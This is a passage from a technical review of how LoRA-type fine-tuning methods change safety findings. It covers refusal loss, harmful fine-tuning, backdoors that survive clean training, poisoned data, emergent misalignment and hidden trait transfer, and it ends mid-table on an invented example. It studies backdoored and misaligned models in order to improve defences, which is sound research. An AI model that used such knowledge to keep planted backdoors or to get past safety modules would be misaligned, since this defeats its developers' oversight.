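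The estimated damage could therefore depend heavily on the method. At rank 16, plain LoRA raised Mistral's harmful rate by 34.7 percentage points, and DoRA raised it by 16.7, about half as much. The base model mattered even more. With plain LoRA at rank 16, the harmful rate after fine-tuning ranged from 11.7% for Llama-3.1 to 82.5% for Mistral, which gave harmful answers to almost half of the requests before fine-tuning.

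### A second dataset changes the ranking

Li and colleagues also trained Llama-2-chat-7B on a set of commonsense questions and measured both accuracy and refusals. The table gives both in per cent:

| Rank | Harmful rate, LoRA | Harmful rate, DoRA | Harmful rate, PiSSA | Accuracy, LoRA | Accuracy, DoRA | Accuracy, PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 59.2 | 61.3 | 61.2 |
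| 32 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 9.4 | 60.5 | 61.9 | 61.9 |
| 64 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 62.8 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

At rank 16, DoRA had the lowest harmful rate of the three methods and plain LoRA had the highest. At ranks 32 and 64, plain LoRA had the lowest. A researcher who tested only one rank could therefore pick either method as the safest, but there is little evidence that either is safer, because a harmful rate of 7.8% has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points here. At rank 64, the gap between plain LoRA and PiSSA is about two requests.

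At ranks 32 and 64, where PiSSA had higher harmful rates, its accuracy was also higher, by 1.4 and 3.1 points. It may have learned more and changed the model more. But at rank 16, both DoRA and PiSSA were more accurate than plain LoRA and had lower harmful rates, so higher accuracy did not always come with a higher harmful rate.

The training data had a larger effect than the variant. With plain LoRA at rank 16, the same model gave harmful answers to 23.7% of the requests after training on Alpaca but to 7.8% after training on commonsense questions.

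### SaLoRA's safety module

SaLoRA, short for safety-alignment preserved low-rank adaptation, is a LoRA variant designed to protect refusals. Li and colleagues first ran about 300 harmful requests, each paired with a safe response, through the original model. For each weight matrix they collected the outputs and found the 32 directions in which these outputs were strongest. If the columns of U are those directions, the safety module is the fixed matrix

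C = I − UUᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Multiplying by C deletes whatever part of a vector lies along the 32 directions. SaLoRA replaces the update BA with CBA, so training can never write to them.

Suppose the outputs for harmful requests lie along the first of two directions, so C is diag(0,1). If training produces a BA with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the update applied to the model has rows (0, 0) and (3, 4). SaLoRA therefore restricts which outputs the update can change, whereas LoRA-Null protects old behaviour by restricting which inputs the update acts on.

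With the module, a harmful request can still produce a different output in the other directions. In the example, a request whose original output was (3, 0) might now produce (3, 5). The part associated with refusal is unchanged, but a later layer could still respond differently to the whole vector.

The module also makes training harder, so SaLoRA uses a special starting point. It takes the leading components of W0, as PiSSA does, then keeps only the part of B that lies along the output directions most active on the new task's data. A residual matrix, W0 − CBA, keeps the model's behaviour unchanged at the start. Without this starting point, SaLoRA was less accurate than plain LoRA on the commonsense questions. That test measured only accuracy, so it does not show how the module and the starting point each affect refusals.

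After training on Alpaca, SaLoRA's harmful rate was between 1.4% and 4.4% on the three Llama models. On Mistral it was 31.7% at rank 16 and 36.5% at rank 32, below the 47.8% before fine-tuning. SaLoRA had a lower harmful rate than plain LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA in every comparison, so its advantage does not depend on which of them is the baseline. Three other defences, each added to plain LoRA on Llama-2-chat-7B at rank 16, had harmful rates of 11.7%, 13.5% and 15.7%. Those differences are within the sampling error, and the order of the three could easily change with a different variant.

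The researchers use linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to explain the damage to refusals. They trained the probes on the original model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them to the fine-tuned models. The probes' accuracy fell by more than 10% in each layer with plain LoRA but hardly changed with SaLoRA. This is good evidence that plain LoRA moved the relevant activations, but weaker evidence that the model lost the distinction, because a probe trained on the fine-tuned model might still find it elsewhere.

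They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the gradient from harmless data overlaps with the weights involved in refusals. The proof concerns the gradient with respect to the whole update and does not depend on how A and B are initialized, so it gives no reason to expect PiSSA to do more damage than plain LoRA.

The SaLoRA results so far come from fine-tuning on harmless data and testing on requests from the same collection used to build its module. Work from 2026 found that SaLoRA helps much less when the fine-tuning data contain harmful examples. This may be partly because the module leaves some output directions open. Harmful examples directly train the model to comply, and that training can act through any of those directions.

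### LoRA and other kinds of efficient fine-tuning

*Efficiency vs. Alignment* (Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues, 2025) compared plain LoRA with three methods that don't use low-rank matrices: IA3, Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning. IA3 multiplies some of the model's internal activations by trained factors. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning leave the network unchanged and place trained vectors, called virtual tokens, in front of the input text.

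The researchers trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on harmless conversations, mostly in six set-ups that varied the dataset, the training objective, the number of epochs and the learning rate (0.00002 or 0.001). They repeated each run three times, which gave 264 models. They discarded 10 that produced invalid output and 19 whose conversational ability had collapsed, then tested the remaining 235 on 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, with Llama Guard 2 as the judge.

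Averaged over all the models, the harmful rate rose by 2.58 points, which was not statistically significant. The kind of method made more difference. IA3 was significantly safer than both prompt-based methods, and plain LoRA was significantly safer than P-Tuning, but the difference between plain LoRA and IA3 was not significant. One of the paper's summaries reports significant safety gains for both LoRA and IA3, but in the paper's statistical tests, only IA3 improved significantly on the original models. Plain LoRA's improvement narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.059).

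Settings within a method could matter as much as the method. For one of the six set-ups, Taraghi and colleagues varied the rank of LoRA and the number of virtual tokens. The table shows the average change in the harmful rate across the four models, in percentage points, so a negative number means a safer model:

| Method and settings | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
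| LoRA, rank 4, 8 or 16 | −4.9 | −6.1 | −7.1 |
| Prompt-Tuning, 20, 50 or 100 tokens | +6.3 | +8.2 | +13.2 |
| P-Tuning, 20, 50 or 100 tokens | +15.3 | −2.3 | −2.6 |

With 20 virtual tokens, P-Tuning looked like the most dangerous method, but with 50 it slightly improved safety. IA3 lowered the harmful rate by about 1 point in the same set-up, so P-Tuning lowered it more than IA3 did at the two larger settings. Taraghi and colleagues conclude that such settings change the size of the effects without reversing the broad pattern. The results for LoRA and Prompt-Tuning support this conclusion, but those for P-Tuning are hard to reconcile with it. None of the differences between individual settings was statistically significant, although a test with four models would detect only the most consistent differences.

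The results for plain LoRA also conflict with those in *SaLoRA*. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with plain LoRA raised its harmful rate by 24 to 35 points in *SaLoRA*, but often made it safer in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*. The training data are a likely cause, because *Efficiency vs. Alignment* used carefully filtered conversations, including answers that GPT-4 had scored highly for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The learning rates, ranks and test requests also differed.

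Neither the learning rate nor the number of epochs had a consistent effect on safety, which is surprising given how much the learning rate affects forgetting. Filtering out models that produced invalid output may have hidden some of the learning rate's effect. These models came mainly from the high learning rate or particular combinations of method and dataset, and they included some of the most heavily altered ones. Excluding them is reasonable for predicting what a usable model will do, but it makes the effects of the high rate look milder than they were.

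The judge is another source of error. When GPT-4.1 replaced Llama Guard 2 as the judge of the same responses, the four methods kept their order, but the harmful rate rose from 17.8% to 21.1% for IA3 and from 13.8% to 15.8% for plain LoRA at rank 4. These shifts of 2 to 3 points are as large as several of the gaps between DoRA and plain LoRA in *SaLoRA*, so gaps this small should not be compared across papers that used different judges.

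Taraghi and colleagues also tested for social bias, using multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions gave too little information to answer, so the correct choice was "unknown". IA3 preserved accuracy on these questions significantly better than plain LoRA did, even though the two had shown no significant difference in refusals of harmful requests.

A smaller experiment with 96 models trained on code had similar results. Safety fell overall compared with the original models, and prompt-based methods again led to the largest drops.

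### Training on harmful answers

When the training data are harmful, a method that learns slowly will look safe. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, tested this with a small harmful dataset and four chat models. They compared plain LoRA with QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a model compressed to four bits, and with AdaLoRA, which varies the rank between matrices. They also included IA3 and full fine-tuning. Three judge models voted on the responses to 1,900 harmful questions. The table gives the harmful rates in per cent:

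| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GLM-4-9B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 35.1 | 53.1 | 24.8 | 2.2 |
| LoRA | 73.6 | 78.1 | 75.4 | 8.9 |
| QLoRA | 68.2 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 11.0 |
| AdaLoRA | 76.0 | 72.6 | 49.3 | 2.4 |
| IA3 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 33.8 | 2.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 73.7 | 79.2 | 80.1 | 51.3 |

On GLM-4, plain LoRA produced a rate of harmful responses 26 points higher than AdaLoRA, but on Llama-3.1 its rate was 2.4 points lower. The size of the effect and the ranking of the two methods both depend on the base model. With 1,900 questions, the standard error is only about 1 point, so sampling error cannot explain the larger gaps.

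Gemma-2 is the clearest example of how the fine-tuning method can change the conclusion. An experimenter would find that the harmful data had almost no effect on it with AdaLoRA, a small effect with plain LoRA, and a large effect with full fine-tuning. Anyone claiming that a model resists harmful fine-tuning therefore needs to name the method, and preferably test several.

The training objective also mattered. The study tested two preference-based objectives, which train on pairs of better and worse answers. One of them raised Gemma-2's harmful rate to 80% with LoRA adapters of the same rank, so the low rate under ordinary LoRA training was not caused by a lack of capacity in the low-rank matrices.

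Zhang and colleagues trained all four adapter methods at a learning rate of 0.0002, which may have been too low for AdaLoRA or IA3. AdaLoRA's rates of harmful responses rose more gradually than plain LoRA's as the amount of data increased, which is consistent with slower learning, although they had levelled off by the full dataset. If full fine-tuning used the same learning rate, its steps were unusually large, which could explain part of its effect on Gemma-2.

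Plain LoRA also reduced general ability more than AdaLoRA did. Across four ordinary benchmarks, average accuracy fell from 74.7% to 68.5% with plain LoRA but only to 74.0% with AdaLoRA. Plain LoRA's largest losses were on Llama-3.1 and GLM-4, at about 8.7 points each. Part of the loss on Llama-3.1 arose because the model often stopped answering in the required format. Plain LoRA therefore seems to have changed the models more, in both intended and unintended ways. A comparison with tuned settings might narrow the gap between the two methods.

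The method affected how much harmful behaviour the models learned more than which kind they learned. Once a model had learned to comply, the categories in which it gave the most harmful answers were similar across base models and across the most effective methods, but they changed with the harmful dataset. At least for this kind of training, a variant that learns less would therefore probably give a weaker version of the same result.

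Zhang and colleagues next tried to restore safety in Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 by training them on safer answers. For most repair methods, the harmful rate of Llama-3.1 fell by similar amounts whether LoRA, QLoRA or AdaLoRA had caused the damage. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers, was the most effective repair overall, but it worked less well on models damaged with LoRA or QLoRA. With Gemma-2, some repairs raised the harmful rate when the earlier training had done little damage. Researchers testing whether a harmful trait can be trained away should therefore vary both the method used to instill it and the method used to remove it.

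### Removing a planted backdoor

In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, Luong and Chen (2026) studied whether training on clean data removes a backdoor. They used BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA for short classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Each model already contained a backdoor that made it choose a fixed label whenever the input included a trigger. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that still get that label after the clean training.

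The table gives the attack success rate in per cent for film reviews, with two kinds of trigger:

| Model and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA | OLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, word | 77.6 | 99.7 | 56.1 | 42.6 | 35.1 |
| BERT, sentence | 68.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| RoBERTa, word | 13.8 | 99.7 | 66.2 | 84.8 | 71.8 |
| RoBERTa, sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 99.3 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
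| LLaMA, word | 33.7 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 92.0 |
| LLaMA, sentence | 14.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The backdoor usually survived under every LoRA-type method. Across all 18 combinations of model, trigger and dataset, the attack success rate stayed above 90% in 16 for plain LoRA, 15 for DoRA and 14 for PiSSA. The variants reduced the rate noticeably more than plain LoRA in a few cases, mostly with word triggers in the two smaller models. On LLaMA they hardly differed from plain LoRA.

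Even the few improvements are uncertain because the methods may not have been tested under the same conditions. Luong and Chen copied the results for plain LoRA and full fine-tuning from an earlier paper. They ran DoRA, PiSSA and OLoRA themselves with a software library's default settings, and reported the best result from several runs. Different settings and selecting the best run could explain much of the apparent advantage. The results do support the conclusion that switching to one of these variants does not reliably remove a backdoor.

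Luong and Chen attribute the backdoor's survival to weak updates rather than to low rank. They analyse a linear classifier and assume that the update BA supports the correct label more than the trigger disturbs it. The backdoor then stops working once the scaling factor s exceeds

(ρ_bd/ρ_eff) × (σ_pre/σ_Δ)

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original weights and of BA. ρ_bd measures how strongly the backdoor pushes towards its label, and ρ_eff measures how strongly the update pushes back. If ρ_bd and ρ_eff are equal, σ_pre is 3 and σ_Δ is 0.1, then s must exceed 30. In the paper's measurements of BERT and RoBERTa, the updates were much weaker than the original weights.

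They also multiplied finished LoRA updates by larger and larger factors. The attack success rate stayed high at first and then dropped sharply, as the theory predicts, but very large factors also reduced accuracy on clean inputs. The theory suggests that variants that make larger updates, as PiSSA tends to at a given learning rate, should remove backdoors more often. This fits some of the BERT results but not the LLaMA results.

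Based on this analysis, the researchers propose regularized low-rank adaptation (RoRA). It randomly drops some of the original weights during training, so that the update has to learn more of the task. It also penalises updates that lie along the original singular directions, and it strengthens the update afterwards. The next table shows the attack success rate on LLaMA when they combined RoRA with each variant:

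| Variant with RoRA | Film reviews, word | Film reviews, sentence | Product reviews, word | Product reviews, sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 2.3 | 11.9 | 4.4 | 10.2 |
| DoRA | 8.0 | 75.1 | 55.5 | 89.2 |
| PiSSA | 32.9 | 14.6 | 66.7 | 94.4 |
| OLoRA | 10.8 | 68.9 | 27.4 | 10.8 |

RoRA's success on LLaMA clearly depends on the LoRA variant, although Luong and Chen describe the defence as independent of it. With sentence triggers in product reviews, the backdoor almost disappeared under plain LoRA and OLoRA but largely survived under DoRA and PiSSA. PiSSA may be a poor match because it starts A and B along the directions that RoRA penalises. That cannot fully explain the results, since DoRA starts as plain LoRA does and OLoRA, like PiSSA, starts from W0. Tuning RoRA separately for each variant might help. Until someone tries this, a defence that works with plain LoRA needs a separate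 test with any other variant.

### Poisoned data and the starting values of A

Fine-tuning can also introduce a backdoor when some of its training data are poisoned, and here learning less is an advantage. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, found that BERT-large was more resistant to new backdoors when trained with plain LoRA than with full fine-tuning, by as much as 30% on some tasks. However, poisoning with random wrong labels lowered accuracy more under plain LoRA.

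These results are compatible with those of Luong and Chen. LoRA can make a backdoor harder to learn from new data, which would make it look safe in one experiment, and also harder to remove once it is in the original weights, which would make LoRA look unsafe in the other.

Liang and colleagues repeated each run five times. They trained plain LoRA at low rank with ten times the learning rate they used for full fine-tuning, which is close to the ratio that Thinking Machines recommend, so bias from a shared learning rate is less of a concern than in most of these studies. They also found that higher ranks made LoRA more robust to wrong labels but less resistant to backdoors. They used the lower learning rate for high ranks. This should make a backdoor harder to learn, so it is unlikely to explain why resistance fell.

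In one experiment, Liang and colleagues changed only the variance of the random numbers that initialize the LoRA matrix A. Standard software sets this variance to 1/(3n), where n is the number of inputs to the layer. They replaced the factor 1/3 with values from 0.001 to 2. Performance after training on clean data stayed about the same, and so did robustness to wrong labels. But a smaller variance made the model more resistant to backdoors and reduced the differences between repeated runs.

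A setting that most papers never mention can therefore change a safety result without changing ordinary accuracy. The paper's theory predicted an effect on both kinds of poisoning, but the effect on wrong labels did not appear. Liang and colleagues suggest this is because the theory assumes A stays near its initial value, whereas training moves it.

The change may also have worked by slowing early training. Reducing the factor from 1/3 to 0.001 makes A's starting values about 18 times smaller. Under the rescaling rule for plain LoRA with Adam, this is equivalent to keeping A's starting values, dividing alpha by 18 and multiplying A's learning rate by 18. The model would change more slowly at first, and it might learn the task before it learned the trigger. Comparing the smaller variance with a smaller alpha would help separate the two explanations.

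### A starting point built for unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as private text it has memorised, while leaving the rest intact. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to initialise LoRA for this purpose, called FILA (Fisher-weighted initialization of low-rank adapters). FILA estimates how important each weight is for the text the model should forget, compared with the text it should keep. It then initialises A and B from the part of W0 that matters most for the unwanted text, and freezes a residual matrix so that the model starts out unchanged.

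Suppose the weight matrix W0 is diag(3,1) and the second row is ten times as important as the first for the unwanted text. FILA weights the rows to get diag(3,10), selects the second component because it is now larger, and then removes the weighting. Training therefore starts from the component with value 1, whereas PiSSA would start from the component with value 3.

FILA's starting point changed how well unlearning worked in experiments. This gives reason to expect that initialization can matter for safety when it uses information about the behaviour in question, which PiSSA's does not. As with PiSSA, though, starting A and B at nonzero values also changes the size of the first steps. Attributing the gain to the choice of components alone would require comparing FILA with other nonzero starts of similar size, each at its own best learning rate.

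## Safety findings that rest on one adapter recipe

Many studies of emergent misalignment in open-weight models use the same rank, alpha and LoRA variant (rsLoRA). There seems to be no published test of whether the effect appears with DoRA, PiSSA, VeRA or LoRA+. The closest evidence comes from studies that compare LoRA with full fine-tuning or compare different LoRA settings, and in some of these the method changed the result.

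### How the recipe spread

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding answers with undisclosed security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to some ordinary questions unrelated to code, roughly 20% of the time for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 4.7% for the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service trains a model, as Nief, Fu and colleagues point out in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), so outsiders know the adapter only for the open model. Drake and Eberstadt report in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (2026) that this adapter was rsLoRA at rank 32 on all linear layers.

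Turner and colleagues then found the same effect with harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They used a rank-1 adapter in some experiments and full fine-tuning in others, on models of up to 14 billion parameters, so the basic phenomenon does not depend on one method. Much of the later work, however, relies on a single adapter recipe. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, used rank-32 rsLoRA on three model families to show that misalignment can appear only when a trigger phrase is present, and lists as an open question whether low-rank adaptation itself produces this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight models and thirteen harmful datasets, but uses rank 32, alpha 64, rsLoRA, a learning rate of 0.00001 and a single seed throughout. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training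 Methods*, used the same rank, alpha and scaling with a learning rate ten times higher, 0.0001.

Studies that share a recipe are easier to compare. But they also share any quirk in the recipe, so researchers can't find it by checking whether the studies agree.

### What one switch changes

rsLoRA divides alpha by √r instead of r, so that high ranks do not learn too slowly. At rank 32 and alpha 64, the scaling factor is

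64/32 = 2 in plain LoRA, and 64/√32 ≈ 11.3 in rsLoRA

In common training software, a single true-or-false option selects between the two. Turning it on has the same effect as running plain LoRA with alpha set to 362.

Two papers that both report "LoRA, rank 32, alpha 64" may therefore describe very different training runs. The table compares four settings from this literature or closely related work. Early speed is the product of the scaling factor, the rank and the learning rate, and it is roughly proportional to how much the first Adam steps change one weight matrix.

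| Setting | Scaling factor | Learning rate | Early speed, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 32, alpha 64, plain LoRA | 2 | 0.00001 | 1 |
| Rank 32, alpha 64, rsLoRA | 11.3 | 0.00001 | 5.7 |
| Rank 32, alpha 64, rsLoRA, higher rate | 11.3 | 0.0001 | 57 |
| Rank 1, alpha 256, either scaling | 256 | 0.00002 | 8 |

These fine-tuning runs are often short, with one pass over several thousand examples, so a model that starts slowly may simply have learned less of the harmful dataset by the end. In a longer run, the slow start might not matter.

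### Insecure code under LoRA and full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt held Betley and colleagues' data fixed and changed the training method. They fine-tuned the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, in both its base and its instruction-tuned form, on the insecure code. As a control, they trained matching models on safe answers to the same coding requests. Each model then answered eight open-ended questions many times, and a judge model scored the answers. The table gives the share of all answers that were both coherent and misaligned:

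| Model | Method | Misaligned after insecure code | Difference from control, in points (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | rsLoRA, rank 32 | 3.41% | +3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) |
| Instruction-tuned | Full fine-tuning | 0.34% | +0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Base | rsLoRA, rank 32 | 1.84% | +1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) |
| Base | Full fine-tuning | 0.06% | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

Training on insecure code with rsLoRA produced broad misalignment in both models, but with full fine-tuning neither model differed clearly from its control. The pattern held across four training seeds, though the intervals are wide, so the size of the LoRA effect is very uncertain.

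The learning rates were 0.00001 for rsLoRA and 0.00002 for full fine-tuning. The two methods were more fairly matched than they appear from these rates alone. Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best rate is about ten times that of full fine-tuning, but used plain scaling with alpha at 32. In that set-up, matching the early speed of this rsLoRA run would take a rate of about 0.00011, which is 5.7 times the rate used here for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt also tried full fine-tuning at rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005 and for one to three epochs. At most 1.6% of coherent prose answers were misaligned in any of these runs, so a poor choice of rate probably does not explain the result.

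Models trained on code often reply to ordinary questions with code, which the judge cannot score for harmful opinions, so some misalignment could go undetected. In a separate test, only about 26% of the Coder model's replies were in prose after full fine-tuning. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised this to about 90%, but still no more than 1.8% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned.

In a single series of runs on the 32-billion-parameter model, the misaligned share fell as rank increased, from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank update has too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, as full fine-tuning can, so it strengthens a general "misaligned persona" that the model already has. Their activation measurements fit this account, but a learning-rate sweep at each rank would be a stronger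 test, because the best rate usually changes with rank. In models with 7 or 14 billion parameters, misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

Emergent misalignment depended even more on the data. When Drake and Eberstadt used bad medical advice instead of insecure code, full fine-tuning made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned. A researcher who used only full fine-tuning would have concluded that bad medical advice causes emergent misalignment in this model and that insecure code does not.

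These results also limit what a matched control can rule out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* includes harmless controls for twelve of its thirteen datasets, trained with the same configuration and seed, so the LoRA set-up cannot by itself produce a difference between the harmful model and its control. But the set-up can still determine how big the difference is, as it did for insecure code in the Qwen models.

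### Two adapters, one misleading result

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested two LoRA settings on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. One was a single rank-1 adapter with an alpha of 256 and a learning rate of 0.00002. The other was a rank-32 adapter on all target matrices, with an alpha of 64 and a learning rate of 0.00001. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on the risky advice again.

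With both adapters, training on the risky advice quickly misaligned the model, and about 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment. The model then stayed aligned when the risky training resumed, which suggested that the safe advice had made it resistant. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again.

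A second adapter gave no protection here, because the flaw was in the data and both adapters reproduced it. The comparison is also hard to use as a test of the adapters themselves, because it changes the rank, alpha, learning rate and number of adapted matrices all at once. It is also unclear from the description of the experiments whether the rank-32 adapter used rsLoRA. For each adapted matrix, the rank-1 adapter's early speed is 8 times that of the rank-32 adapter if the rank-32 adapter used plain scaling, but only about 1.4 times if it used rsLoRA.

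### Hidden traits and the learning rate

A conclusion about LoRA has already been overturned in the related field of subliminal learning, which studies how a trait passes from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to it. For example, a "teacher" model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers starts naming the cat as its favourite animal.

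Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 examples at ranks from 1 to 512, all at a learning rate of 0.0002. For cats, the share of answers naming the animal was 15.4% at rank 1, peaked at 39.0% at rank 8 and fell to 1.2% at rank 256. Full fine-tuning transferred nothing. They concluded that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the peak using the same learning rate for every rank, but it disappeared when they tuned the rate for each rank. The lowest ranks had needed a much higher learning rate, and with it they transferred the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning and every LoRA rank tested transferred the trait strongly, so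 LoRA makes the transfer easier but is not required for it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also reports hidden traits at ranks 64 and 256 in a model that handles images, and a trait that persisted under full fine-tuning.

Even with tuning, the result depends on how the experimenter chooses the learning rate. Feng and colleagues mainly chose the rate that gave the strongest trait, which is a sensible way to test whether a method can transfer the trait at all. When they instead chose the rate with the lowest loss on held-out number sequences, as an ordinary developer might, transfer still declined with rank for cats and dolphins, and owls and dogs showed little transfer at any rank.

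More complex traits may also favour different ranks. In a follow-up experiment, the hidden trait was a backdoor that made the model answer in French whenever a question contained a female name. It transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and not at all with full fine-tuning.

### The missing tests

As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to test DoRA, PiSSA, VeRA or LoRA+ for emergent misalignment, hidden trait transfer or planted deceptive behaviour. The closest is Luong and Chen's work on backdoors, but those backdoors only changed the label in short classification tasks, which is very different from making a model deceive its users.

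The gap matters little for LoRA+ and rsLoRA, since plain LoRA with a larger alpha should reproduce them. Theory only suggests how the other variants would behave. DoRA seems the most likely to agree with plain LoRA, because the two are close in most other measurements. PiSSA learns mainly in the leading components, and nobody knows whether a misaligned persona is easier to strengthen there. VeRA severely restricts the update, and Feng and colleagues found that restricting or penalising an update often strengthened hidden traits. For example, a strong penalty on the size of A and B raised the transfer at rank 128 from 0% to 78% on a small dataset. VeRA might therefore transmit a simple trait unusually well, or it might be too limited to learn the trait at all.

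### A replication across variants

A useful replication could be fairly small. Five methods would cover the main possibilities:

- Plain LoRA, with the scaling factor of the original study (11.3 for the usual rsLoRA recipe), checks that the effect appears in the first place.
- PiSSA changes the starting directions, and it differs most from plain LoRA in forgetting and in where the weights change.
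- DoRA is widely used and changes the form of the update. It matters most in tests of defences, since some that work with plain LoRA have failed with DoRA.
- VeRA tests whether the finding depends on how much the adapter can learn.
- Full fine-tuning shows whether the finding needs a low-rank update.

With a smaller budget, the three most informative runs would be plain LoRA, PiSSA and full fine-tuning. LoRA+ and rsLoRA do not need separate runs, but a plain LoRA run with alpha several times larger would be worth adding.

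Each method then needs its own learning-rate sweep, for example five rates spanning a factor of a hundred. The ranges should differ, because PiSSA usually needs lower rates than plain LoRA, and VeRA may need quite different ones. Copying plain LoRA's settings, as *LoRA-Patch* does for its DoRA adapters, is probably harmless for DoRA but would be risky for PiSSA. If the best rate is at the edge of a range, the sweep has to extend past that edge.

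Several seeds are essential when the effect is small. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 4.25%, 1.75% and 2.75% for three seeds of the same insecure-code run, and the interval for the first seed runs from 0.25% to 11.75%. If these had been single runs of three variants, one variant would have looked more than twice as misaligned as another. When a teacher model generates the training data, studies should vary the seed for generation as well as for training, because Nief and colleagues found that the dataset's seed explained most of the variation in hidden trait transfer.

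The first sweep would take 25 runs. Four more seeds at two promising learning rates for each method would add 40, and a harmless control for every run would bring the total to 130. That is not excessive for a 7-billion-parameter model. Nief and colleagues ran about 10,000 experiments, mostly on models of this size or smaller, at just under an hour each on one graphics card. Full fine-tuning would take more compute. Bad medical advice would be a better first dataset than insecure code because it produces strong misalignment even at 7 billion parameters, and differences between methods are hard to see when every misalignment rate is near zero.

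### Safety at equal target performance

The last step is to plot safety against target performance for every run and, if possible, for several checkpoints within each run. From a table of harmful response rates alone, readers can't tell whether a method protects the model or has barely trained it.

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue for anchoring safety comparisons to a specific skill that the fine-tuning is meant to teach. They trained four models on five harmless datasets, four of which have checkable answers, and tested them on 1,840 unsafe requests. They compared LoRA with SafeLoRA, a defence that takes a finished LoRA update and projects parts of it onto the directions that separate the safety-trained model from its untrained base. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics show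 why accuracy has to be next to the harmful rate:

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.94% | 5.11% |
| LoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 68.46% | 6.93% |
| SafeLoRA, safest checkpoint | 49.73% | 2.50% |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate checkpoint | 67.78% | 3.18% |

SafeLoRA's safest checkpoint had lost most of what LoRA had learned. Its most accurate checkpoint lost less than 1 point of accuracy and was almost as safe, with a 0.68-point difference in harmful rate that is small enough to be chance. SafeLoRA looks good in both rows, but only the last row shows that its benefit does not come from failing to learn. SafeLoRA did not always help. On science questions with Qwen-8B, its most accurate checkpoint had a higher harmful rate than LoRA's (9.74% against 5.71%) and lower accuracy.

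Vishnubhotla and colleagues also found that the measured rate of harmful replies can be misleading. Models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions sometimes answered unsafe requests with a single letter or word, and the judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these replies unsafe. They recommend always measuring the perplexity of the replies to catch incoherent text. Results also depended on the test. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the original model on one set of unsafe requests and less safe on another. A replication across LoRA variants would therefore need to use the same requests and judge for every method, and preferably two sets of requests and two judges.

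For emergent misalignment, target performance means how well the model has learned the narrow harmful dataset. Measures of this can include the loss on held-out examples or the share of insecure code in new coding answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run with better broad alignment at a similar or lower training loss. This suggests that changing the schedule mostly moves a model along a single curve of broad alignment against training loss. A LoRA variant whose runs fell clearly off that curve would have a real effect on misalignment.

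The following example is invented. A developer wants to compare two defences for fine-tuning on a harmless task. Filtering removes suspicious examples from the training data, and a penalty discourages changes to the leading components of the weights. The developer tests both with plain LoRA and with PiSSA:

| Adapter | Learning rate | Filtering: accuracy | Filtering: harmful rate | Penalty: accuracy | Penalty: harmful rate |
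|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 0.0001 | 60% | 6% | 60% | 10% |
| PiSSA | 0.00003 | 60% | 8% | 45% | 5% |
| PiSSA | 0.0001 | 68% | 18% | 52% | 8% |
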